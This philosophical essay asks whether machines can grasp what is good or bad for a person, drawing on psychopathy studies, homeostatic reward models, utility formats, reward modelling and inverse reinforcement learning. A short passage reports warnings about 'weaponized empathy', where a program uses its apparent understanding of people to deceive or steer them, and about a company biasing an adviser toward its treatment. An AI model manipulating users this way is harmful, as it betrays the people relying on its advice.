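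Gularte then argues that to understand fully that another person, Job, is suffering, you have to call up something like Job's experience and treat it as his. People do something similar when they remember the taste of a meal and treat it as last week's. If Job's suffering is −8 and Caligula adds 5 points of delight when he calls it up, the total is −3, which represents a much milder suffering than Job's. Caligula can represent Job's suffering accurately only if he stops enjoying it. So only someone who doesn't fully understand another person's suffering can be indifferent to it or delight in it.

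A representation of suffering probably doesn't have to be as unpleasant as the suffering itself. Gularte considers the objection that Caligula could keep his picture of Job's suffering separate from his delight, and replies that all the feelings in a unified mind contribute to one overall balance. That may be true of how Caligula feels, but he could still know which part of the feeling represents Job's suffering. The argument also seems to prove too much, since it implies that a kind nurse would understand a patient's pain less well while enjoying a cup of tea, because the tea would improve her overall balance.

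Gularte also assumes that people fully understand an experience only while they are vividly reliving or imagining it. He makes his conclusion conditional on this, and accepts that most purposes require less understanding. A doctor who relived every patient's pain, for example, would find it hard to work. The argument adds no new obstacle for machines, because a machine without affect can't call up a feeling of −8 at all. It would fail Gularte's test because it doesn't feel, whether or not it could care in some other way.

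### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy provides some evidence about whether people can know what is bad without caring. According to *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, the most widely used diagnostic tool is a checklist of 20 characteristics, each scored on a three-point scale. Some of these concern feelings and relationships. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who shaped the modern concept in 1941, emphasised an inability to love others and a lack of remorse.

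In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave psychopaths, delinquents who weren't psychopaths, and healthy people moral dilemmas about harming someone for a greater good. Some of the harms required physical contact, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, and some did not, such as diverting a runaway train towards him. All three groups judged the harms that required contact to be less permissible, and the psychopaths' judgements followed the same pattern as everyone else's. Cima and colleagues conclude that emotional processes are not necessary for judging such dilemmas, and that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but do not care about it.

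This conclusion goes further than the result. People can give the same verdicts for different reasons, and most adults have had plenty of chances to learn what others condemn. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) later noted that studies of explicit moral judgement had failed to find consistent deficits in psychopaths. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a small but statistically significant link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. If moral judgement depended heavily on concern for others, one would expect a larger link. The findings may be mixed because psychopathy interferes mainly with judgements that require imagining a victim's distress, particularly fear.

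In another test, people have to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would then be fine. Earlier research suggested that psychopaths miss this difference. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses a study by Aharoni and colleagues, who told participants that exactly half the items belonged in each category. Under these conditions, overall psychopathy did not predict worse performance. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, which *Psychopaths and blame* finds unsurprising, because intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use language. But participants who scored higher on the affective part of the psychopathy checklist did worse.

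Someone who sorts rules this way is doing something like what a language model does when it learns from text what people call wrong. The strategy evidently works well, but the result for the affective part of the checklist suggests that it works better in some cases than in others.

Psychopathy seems to affect what people would do more than what they judge to be right. *Rational, emotional, or both* cites studies that link it to choosing an action that harms one person for the greater good, but not to judging that action morally right. A study of American online workers asked some participants whether they personally found the actions in a set of dilemmas acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's knowledge of society's standards, it should relate to the answers in both groups in the same way. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, the results suggest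 that personal standards and knowledge of society's standards both play a role.

On this evidence, people can lose much of their concern for others and keep most of their knowledge of right and wrong. This challenges the first premise but doesn't refute it. Many psychopaths may have some concern left, and a defender of the premise can say that psychopaths lack full understanding. But the defender then has to explain what else an unmoved person gets wrong. Otherwise, the premise is true only because "full understanding" has been defined to include being moved.

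*Rational, emotional, or both* suggests one way caring might matter. Psychopathic people can respond to emotional information when they attend to it, but they don't appear to use it in further decisions. Similarly, an adviser who didn't care might answer every question about a patient's loneliness correctly but never think to ask whether she was lonely. That would be a defect in an adviser, but it is less clear that it would be a defect in understanding. Engineers could partly correct it by training a machine to ask.

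### Reward as relief from need

Psychopaths can go hungry, get hurt and die like anyone else. A chess program avoids moves that would lose the game, but losing doesn't harm it. The second and third premises imply that this difference matters, and that nothing can motivate the program the way hunger motivates an animal.

Francis Heylighen develops a similar idea in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen traces the difference to *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts. An organism dies if this process stops, so some things help it and others threaten it, and he thinks this is the origin of good and bad. Animals don't have to die to learn what is bad for them. Taste, for example, stands in for natural selection when it makes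 an animal spit out a bitter berry that could have poisoned it.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical account of how needs could produce reward. *Homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity has an ideal level, or *set point*. Keramati and Gutkin define an animal's *drive*, D, as its distance from its set points:

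D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that the modeller chooses. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

With one quantity, and with n and m both equal to 1, D is the gap between the present level and the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a piece of food adds 3.

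| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The same food is good for a hungry animal and bad for a full one. Other values of n and m make the model more realistic. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of its gap. Raising energy from 6 to 9 then gives a reward of 16 − 1 = 15, while raising it from 7 to 10 gives 9 − 0 = 9, so food is worth more to the hungrier animal. Needs also interact. If the animal with an energy level of 6 is also 5 units short of water, eating lowers its drive from √(4⁴ + 5⁴), or about 29.7, to √(1⁴ + 5⁴), or about 25.0. The reward for eating is now only about 4.7, because the animal is still very thirsty.

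Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal gives less weight to later rewards, maximising its total reward also minimises its total deviation from its set points, with later deviations given less weight in the same way. Seeking reward and staying in good condition are then the same task. The theory also explains how animals prepare for needs they don't yet have. In one experiment, animals received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals received the signal alone, and their temperature rose above normal.

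This account gives the third premise a definite meaning by making outcomes good or bad for an agent relative to its own condition. But it covers only part of what is good for a person. The patient's wish to finish her book doesn't correspond to anything her body keeps near a set point, and she may skip meals and lose sleep to finish it. The formula also gives her no reason to care whether her son is hungry. Psychopaths have all the bodily needs in the model but little concern for anyone else's, so having needs can't be enough to make someone care about another person's suffering. A defender of the argument can still claim that needs are necessary, but would have to explain how concern for oneself turns into concern for others.

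### Machines built to need things

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that could be harmed. They suggested making the robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that each could detect damage to its own body, and giving them the task of keeping themselves in a condition to survive. Such a robot could evaluate events by how they affected its own condition, and Man and Damasio thought this might give it something like feelings.

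*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a simulated body in a very simple virtual world. To "survive," the agent has to use the resources there to meet three competing needs, which it treats as different in kind. Solms and colleagues explain why with the example of an animal caught in a burning building. If overheating at 8 out of 10 and suffocation at 8 out of 10 were added into a total need of 16 out of 20, the animal could reduce the total just by avoiding the flames, and it would suffocate.

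At each step, the simulation sends the agent a limited set of signals about its body and surroundings. The agent can't observe its real condition directly, so it has to infer which need is most urgent and which plan is most likely to meet it. It also tracks its confidence in each plan and changes course when events don't match its predictions.

In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers who study animal and artificial consciousness chose *hedonic place preference* as the most compelling test for consciousness in a non-human agent. Zebrafish, for example, return to a place where they have received cocaine, although the drug meets no nutritional need, and many scientists infer that the fish like how it feels. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would similarly return to a place with signals that used to come before relief from a need, even when the relief no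 longer followed. Their paper reports no experiment in which the agent did this.

They don't consider the behaviour decisive anyway, since a machine with a faulty sensor and no experiences could pass the same test. Their argument depends on the mechanism. Because the agent can be wrong about its own needs, they think it has a point of view distinct from the facts. From that point of view, some states are better than others, the needs differ in quality, and one need at a time takes priority. On their account, a feeling simply is a state with these features, so they conclude that these agents may plausibly feel something.

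A sceptic can accept the description of the agent and still reject the conclusion. A navigation app can be wrong about where a car is, but few people think it feels like anything to be the app. The argument also uses "qualitative" in two senses, to mean different in kind and to describe how something feels. The agent's needs could differ in kind, as blood groups do, without feeling like anything.

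A related objection is that the agent's reward signal has merely been hijacked. Solms and colleagues reply that human addiction could be described in the same way. They are right that this description doesn't rule out feeling, but we have other reasons to think that people with addictions feel something, including what they tell us and how similar their brains are to ours.

Even if the sceptic is wrong and the agent has feelings about its three needs, it would still be far from understanding a human life. Snails, to which Carruthers attributes valence, are also far from understanding one.

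Heylighen agrees with Solms and colleagues that language models have nothing at stake. Solms and colleagues observe that when a language model makes something up, the error has no consequences for its survival. Heylighen adds that language models produce outputs for others and get their goals from users' prompts. His account gives less support to the claim that the agent with three needs has anything at stake, because its design doesn't require it to produce its own parts. But he doesn't conclude that machines need drives to deal with value. He thinks language models absorb human values from text well enough to focus on what is relevant, and that the real challenge is to make sure they apply these values intelligently.

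### Simulated needs and trained preferences

Programmers can easily give a machine needs in the homeostatic sense. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, applies the idea to artificial agents. Critics may reply that a simulated need is not a real need, just as a simulated storm is not wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the objection depends on whether a need is more like a storm or a calculation.

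If having a need just means acting to keep some quantity near a set point, a simulation can have needs. If it means that the system will cease to exist without something, a number labelled "energy" does not give a program a need, because a researcher can run the program again when the number reaches zero. A robot vacuum cleaner comes closer to meeting this second definition, since it stops without electricity and returns to its dock when its battery is low, but nobody thinks that it understands why anything is good or bad.

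A defender of the argument therefore has to decide what counts as a need. If the definition is loose, some machines already have needs and the fourth premise is false. A strict definition based on autopoiesis makes the premise true of present machines, but then it is harder to see why understanding a patient's choice should depend on producing one's own cells.

Perhaps a language model could have something at stake without having needs. A trained model may consistently prefer helping the patient to misleading her. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and counts an animal's sense of taste as part of its value system because natural selection produced it. Training is a kind of selection too. He can answer that natural selection favoured what helped the animal, whereas training favours what helps the model's users. But people bred sheepdogs to be useful to shepherds, and a sheepdog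 still wants to herd sheep. The comparison is imperfect because a sheepdog also has a body to keep alive, which may be partly why we believe it minds being shut indoors.

Accounts of well-being differ on whether a machine can have something at stake. On a desire theory, the model has something at stake if its trained preferences are real desires. The Vulcan with her unfinished treatise is a similar case, because her project can fail even though nothing ever feels bad to her. A hedonist will say nothing is at stake for a machine unless it can feel pleasure or pain. Neither account mentions needs, so the third premise requires a separate defence.

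It is also hard to show that a trained preference is a desire and not just a tendency, like a river's tendency to run downhill. One sign of a desire is that a being tries another way to get something when the first way fails. Language models that work through tasks step by step often do this, but usually to reach a goal that a user gave them.

### A judge with nothing at stake

Having something at stake can also make it harder to understand a situation. Courts don't let a judge decide a dispute about her own house. The patient's son may love her but struggle to see why she might choose the shorter life, because he would lose her sooner. A surgeon who has spent ten years perfecting the operation may overrate it. The indifferent doctor has no such reason to misjudge the choice.

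Some of Yun and colleagues' participants liked the model's detachment. One compared it to "someone holding up a third-person mirror of myself", and participants felt it was analysing them without judging. They also compared two charts of their values, one from the model and one from their own survey answers, without knowing which was which. Five of the 20 thought the model's chart represented them better. One participant had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that if she took the survey again she might be more opinionated, as the model had been.

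The other 15 preferred the chart based on their own answers, so the model was not generally the better judge. Its detachment also didn't stop it from misleading people. One man had given the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. He began to doubt his own answer when he read the model's explanation, whereas someone who cared about him might have asked him about it before giving a score.

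A judge deciding who gets a house has no stake in the outcome, but she has a home of her own and some idea of what it would be like to lose it. The comparison with her is a reason to want an adviser who has nothing to gain from the patient's choice, but it doesn't show that an adviser who had never had anything to lose would do as well.

A machine with no interests of its own can still give advice that serves someone else's interests. Yun and colleagues observe that a chatbot has no reputation to protect and no feelings to hurt. But they also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a program uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or steer them. In their study, 85% of participants were concerned about companies creating profiles of their values. A company that sold the patient's treatment could train the adviser to recommend it. The advice could then be as biased as that of a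 surgeon who cared about the money, even though the adviser would not care about it.

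## How a machine can represent and learn value

Any machine that recommends one life over another has to store how good each one is. A company could bias the patient's adviser just by raising its score for one treatment, without giving it any false beliefs about medicine. The format a machine uses to store value also limits what it can get right. The simplest format is one number for each option, which can't express some comparisons that people make quite often. Richer formats can, but they are harder to build. Learning people's values is difficult in any format, because people with very different values can make the same choices.

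### A single number

A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options that a person prefers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) sets out the two conditions that theories of choice usually start from. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold for a finite set of options, we can always rank the options and number them.

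If the patient prefers surgery to drugs and drugs to waiting, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, but so do 100, 2 and 1, because the scores show only the order. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions, they also determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the scores. The standard gamble relies on this when it gives a state of health a weight of 0.7.

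Transitivity can fail when a machine serves several people. Suppose the patient ranks surgery first, then drugs, then waiting. Her son ranks drugs first, then waiting, then surgery, and her doctor ranks waiting first, then surgery, then drugs. Two of the three prefer surgery to drugs, two prefer drugs to waiting, and two prefer waiting to surgery. No scores can match these majorities, because surgery would have to score higher than drugs, drugs higher than waiting, and waiting higher than surgery. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences are transitive.

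Completeness can fail even for one person. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career, with a somewhat higher salary perhaps, would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form:

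1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

Options related in this way are *incommensurable*, and no single scale can represent the relation between them. If neither career has the higher score, both have the same score, say 7. The improved legal career then scores slightly more, say 7.2, and ranks above the musical one.

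One objection is that the chooser may not know enough. The improved legal career might really be better than the musical one, which would make the third premise false. Ignorance surely explains some hard choices, but it is a less convincing explanation for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the choice would probably stay hard even if the student could predict exactly what each option would achieve.

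Other critics appeal to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Perhaps "better" has borderline cases too, and it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from real incomparability.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, concludes instead that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal, because they can be *on a par*. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity. To show that they are at least comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. If a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable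 one, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics have some reason to distrust this reasoning, because it resembles the old argument that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else.

Using a single number to value each option causes trouble whichever side of this dispute is right. Suppose the patient has thought about her options for weeks, and neither the longer, painful life with treatment nor the shorter, comfortable one without it seems better to her. An adviser with one number for each option has to record a tie. If the hospital then offers free parking to everyone who has the treatment, the adviser will recommend the treatment, even if free parking wouldn't settle the choice for her.

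### A set of scales

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz suggest that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang turns this into a design for a machine, which would contain several scoring systems that weigh its objectives slightly differently and would prefer one option to another only if all of them agreed. Two scales are enough to reproduce Raz's example:

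| Career | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | 7 |
| Improved law | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Music | 7 | 5 |

Improved law scores higher than law on both scales, so the machine ranks it higher. Music scores higher than law on scale 1 but lower on scale 2, so the machine ranks neither above the other, and improving law by 0.2 doesn't change that. If law gained 2.5 points on each scale, however, it would score 7.5 and 9.5, beating music on both, and the machine would rank it above music.

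A more common approach keeps a separate number for each objective and discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining options form the *Pareto front*. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States that simulated hundreds of rules for allocating organs and recorded the deaths, regional inequality and transport distances under each. The researchers could discard the rules outside the Pareto front, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

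The Pareto front is useful for this, but it ranks few options against each other. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option does better on one objective, so both are on the front, yet nobody finds the choice hard. The front also doesn't distinguish options that are equal from options that are incommensurable. A set of scales can do better because it includes only reasonable weightings, none of which favours the cake.

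However, somebody has to decide which weightings are reasonable, and any exact boundary will look arbitrary. With the two scales above, the legal career becomes better than the musical one as soon as it improves by more than 2 points. It is hard to believe that a real choice of career has such a precise threshold. Philosophers who attribute hard choices to vagueness could say that they would expect this, and treat each scale as one way of making "better" precise. The format is therefore compatible with both their view and Hájek and Rabinowicz's.

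A machine that has no preference may still have to act. According to Wang, it could hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. For the patient's adviser, handing the choice to her is clearly best, because it is her life. But a self-driving car can't stop to consult its passengers about every trade-off between speed and risk. Picking at random seems fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for the patient's choice. Wang argues that people sometimes resolve a hard choice by reconsidering what matters to them, and that no existing machine can change its objectives this way. Wang also doubts that we should want machines to do so, since their new objectives might conflict with ours.

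The machine also needs to remember its past choices. Suppose it accepts any option that isn't worse than what it has. It starts with law (5 and 7) and swaps it for music (7 and 5), which is allowed because each career is better on one scale. Then someone offers it a legal career slightly worse than the first (4.8 and 6.8). Again each career is better on one scale, so it accepts, and it ends up worse off on both scales than when it started. John Broome's remedy is that someone who has chosen music over law has also turned down every worse legal career, and should not take one later without repudiating the first choice.

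Caspar Hare raised a different problem, about risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide your career. The first bet gives you improved law for heads and improved music for tails, and the second gives you music for heads and law for tails. If each improvement is worth 0.2, the first bet averages 6.2 on both scales and the second averages 6, so the first is better on both. But if you compare the bets one result at a time, neither heads nor tails gives you a reason to prefer the first, because improved law isn't better than music and improved music isn't better than law. Hare thinks you should take the first bet. To reach that answer, a machine needs a rule for comparing the averages, because requiring the scales to agree doesn't settle whether to compare averages or individual results.

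### What the scores leave out

A set of scales can rightly leave the patient's options unranked and still omit something that would change her mind. Suppose treatment would leave her with six years instead of ten, and she needs eight to finish her book. The adviser rates her comfort at 3 out of 10 without the treatment and 8 out of 10 with it. One scale gives a point for each year and half a point for each point of comfort, so the longer life scores higher, 11.5 to 10. The other gives a full point for each, so the shorter life scores higher, 14 to 13. Because the scales disagree, they leave the options unranked. Then a friend offers to write half the book with her, so that six years would be enough. She now has much less reason to want the extra years, but the scores stay the same because the offer changes neither her years nor her comfort.

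An engineer could add points for finishing the book, but the adviser would also need information about how a co-author affects the chance of finishing it, which the points don't provide. Fixed points also can't represent how one good changes the value of another. A visit from her son means a lot to the patient on a day when she can talk, and much less when pain makes conversation impossible. If a visit is always worth 3 points and an afternoon's rest always worth 2, the adviser will recommend the visit on both days.

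*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses several formats that could help, including the *conditional preference network*, which stores preferences together with the circumstances in which they hold. It could record that someone prefers a visit over rest when the pain is mild, but rest when it is severe. The paper also proposes that machines learn evaluative concepts and use them in making decisions, since people construct many of their preferences from their reasons and values. An adviser that had learned why the patient found her last hospital stay undignified could apply that reason to a treatment she had never considered.

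The adviser also has to represent whom something is good for. If the hospital had trained it on combined ratings from patients and their families, a high score for the longer life might partly reflect the son's wish not to lose his mother. That wish matters, but it isn't a fact about how good her life would be for her, and nobody could tell from the score alone how much of it came from his wish.

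Most comparisons are made in a particular respect. Two careers may be easy to compare in pay but incommensurable in the purpose they give. If the patient asks which option is better for her friendships, she can't get the answer from overall scores of 11.5 and 10. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by using a vector, a list of numbers with a separate reward for each value. Such a system could rate the same option highly for independence and poorly for safety.

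The value of something also depends on what it is compared with. Being able to walk half a mile is good news for someone who spent last year in bed and bad news for someone who used to walk ten miles. An adviser that reported only a score for walking half a mile would give both people the same message.

Finally, reinforcement learning systems often judge a whole course of events by adding up the rewards at each step. A life whose four stages are rated 3, 5, 7 and 9 gets the same total, 24, as one rated 9, 7, 5 and 3, though many people would much rather have the life that gets better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly points out that whether an act keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. Engineers can solve the problem by including the relevant history in the description of each step, but they have to know which parts are relevant.

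According to the paper, a list of every comparison between possible lives would take up an enormous amount of space and give almost no guidance on a choice that wasn't on it. A single number is appealing partly because it is compact, so a better format should keep some of that advantage.

### Learning scores from choices

Developers of chatbots rarely write scores by hand. They train a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, to predict which of two answers raters will choose, and then use its scores as the chatbot's reward. The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

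P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training works in the other direction. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the gap that makes this result most likely is about 1, so training moves the scores towards that gap. Because the reward model calculates scores from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

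Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 make the same predictions as scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of how good an answer is. If the patient's adviser had learned only from comparisons between treatments, it might be able to rank two lives without being able to judge whether either was worth living. The EQ-5D weights avoid this problem because their 0 and 1 have fixed meanings. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a similar remedy in a model that learns both an average score and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone can't determine these two quantities, but adding data on whether each answer exceeds two fixed levels of quality makes it possible to recover them.

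The formula also assumes that the person compares scores on one scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gaps add up to 2 and A should beat C 88% of the time. Chawla and colleagues tested a weaker assumption, that the chance of A beating C should be at least as high as the larger of the other two chances. The weaker assumption must hold whenever choices come from a single ordering plus independent random noise.

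Researchers asked seven language models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50, including jokes, cities and people in danger from a runaway car. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies were too large and frequent for a single ranking with random noise to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options the same. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

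Chawla and colleagues suggest that each ordering may represent a different system of values, absorbed from the many people who wrote the training text and rated the answers. That is possible for the moral dilemmas. But it took the equivalent of almost five orderings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people, a factual question that doesn't involve values. The team's simulations also showed that its method becomes less reliable with five orderings. Some of the orderings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing.

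### What a split vote means

A reward model that has learned a gap of 1 doesn't capture why 73 out of 100 people chose the treatment. Each person might lean weakly towards it and choose it 73% of the time. Or 73 might be certain they want it and 27 equally certain they don't. Or 46 might want it while the other 54 have no preference and, when forced to answer, split evenly, adding 27 votes to the 46.

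Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no amount of anonymous, forced-choice data can separate such possibilities. They also show which extra questions would do so. One is to ask the same person twice, and the other is to let people decline to choose. For the three groups above, their model predicts the following:

| Group of 100 people | Two different people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People decline to choose, if allowed |
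|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans weakly towards treatment | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| 73 firmly want it and 27 firmly don't | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 46 firmly want it and 54 have no preference | 39% | 27% | 54% |

The difference matters to the patient. If people lean only weakly toward one option, the adviser can reasonably treat some of the disagreement as noise. If they are firmly divided, a recommendation based on the majority will be wrong for more than a quarter of them every time, so the adviser should find out which group the patient belongs to. If most have no preference, the adviser should help her think through the choice before recommending anything.

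Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data. The method also assumes that, given a person's settled preferences, her second answer doesn't depend on her first. But people remember what they said and like to seem consistent, which would make weak preferences look firm. The option to decline also lumps together people who are indifferent, people who find the options incommensurable and people who would rather not answer. Wang doubts that a separate "incommensurable" button would help, because most people don't have the concept. When someone declines to choose between two lives, it might be more practical for the interviewer to improve one slightly and ask again. Indifferent people should then choose the improved life. This still wouldn't separate incommensurability from ignorance, since people who find the lives incommensurable and people who are unsure might both decline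 again.

### Inferring values from behaviour

A machine could also learn from what people do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for this in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one of their reasons for inferring a reward, instead of copying the behaviour, was that the reward is often a much shorter description of that behaviour. An inferred reward can also be more useful in new circumstances. If the patient could no longer manage the stairs to her study, a machine that had only copied her daily climb would have nothing to suggest, but one that had inferred that she goes there to write could suggest moving her desk.

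Some ambiguity in the inferred reward is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Giving the patient 5 points when she enters a room and taking them away when she leaves doesn't change it either, at least if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a more general version of this ambiguity remains even when the machine has the right model of how the person makes decisions.

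*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a more serious problem that arises when the machine doesn't know how rational the person is. The paper divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Suppose the patient skips her morning painkillers. Three explanations fit this behaviour. She may want a clear head for writing and plan sensibly. She may want comfort above all and keep forgetting the pills. Or she may want comfort and a foggy head, and reliably do the opposite of what would get her these things.

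Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Watching the patient for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume full knowledge of what she would do in every situation, and that still isn't enough to work out what she wants.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If we start with the sensible explanation of the patient's behaviour, reverse everything she wants, and have the planner pursue the opposite of its reward, the two reversals cancel out. The new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. We therefore can't distinguish what she wants from what she most wants to avoid by choosing the simplest explanation.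 The same problem arises in a formula that many researchers use for imperfect choosers. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how rational the chooser is. Changing the sign of both β and U leaves their product the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that she wants nothing and just carries out a fixed programme of actions. A sensible explanation has to contain extra information about her biases, including how strong each is. This part of the argument is less secure, since they defend it mainly with examples and call the claim a conjecture. The argument about reversal doesn't depend on it.

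The problem also affects preference learning, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula, because the formula for imperfect choosers reduces to it when there are two options and β is 1. Developers assume that people click on the answer they think is better. That is sensible, but the clicks alone don't support it over the theory that everyone clicks on the answer they think is worse. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because we then have to assume that they are sincere and know what they want.

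*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that a machine should assume people are *resource-rational*, meaning they make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. On this assumption, forgetting pills is an understandable lapse, and the patient's considered decisions are better evidence of her values than her hurried ones. The reversed explanation becomes implausible, because finding the worst option every time takes as much calculation as finding the best. This is a good reason to think machines can learn a lot about people's values in practice. It is compatible with what Armstrong and Mindermann conclude, which is only that a machine needs some assumption about what people want or how rational they are, since resource rationality is such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had also considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

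The assumption also has to allow for people's behavior to change as they learn. During her first months of chronic pain, the patient may try several routines before she learns which ones help. Most methods treat a person's way of acting as fixed, so they could wrongly infer settled preferences from her early experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what someone values while she is still learning how to get it.

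### Rewards for more than one value

Many researchers have recently tried to stop a single reward from hiding differences between people and between values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that training a language model against one reward model tends to make its answers more uniform and narrow the range of values they express. One alternative is a *max-min* rule, which protects whoever would do worst by choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. Suppose one way of answering scores 9 with one group of users and 2 with another, while a second way scores 5 with both. The first has the higher average, 5.5 against 5, but the max-min rule chooses the second. Whether that is fairer depends on how many people are in each group and how bad a score of 2 is, and the rule takes neither into account.

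*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) surveys methods that leave the trade-off open until someone uses the system. Developers train the system for several objectives, and the user sets how much each one counts. The patient could turn a dial towards comfort or towards years of life. This accommodates differences between patients better than one set of weights for everybody, but it helps least when the choice is hard, because a patient who can't decide between comfort and time won't know where to set the dial.

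*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises an earlier step, collecting the data. Developers usually make people state a preference even between options they can't compare, which the paper argues makes the whole procedure flawed from the start. That seems too strong for everyday questions, where most people do prefer a clear answer to a muddled one. But the criticism is fair for choices like the patient's. If the form she filled in never let her say that she couldn't compare the options, a reward with several parts can't recover that information.

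### What an adequate representation must contain

The failures above suggest what a machine would have to represent in order to advise the patient well:

1. **Incommensurable options.** With only one number for each option, free parking decides how long she lives.
2. **Limits on reasonable trade-offs.** If every weighting is allowed, a piece of cake can't be ranked below preventing the Holocaust.
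3. **Earlier choices and a rule for acting without a preference.** Otherwise, a series of permissible swaps can leave someone worse off on every scale.
4. **For whom, in what respect and compared with what.** A total score can mix the son's good with his mother's, can't answer a question about her friendships, and treats half a mile as the same achievement for everyone.
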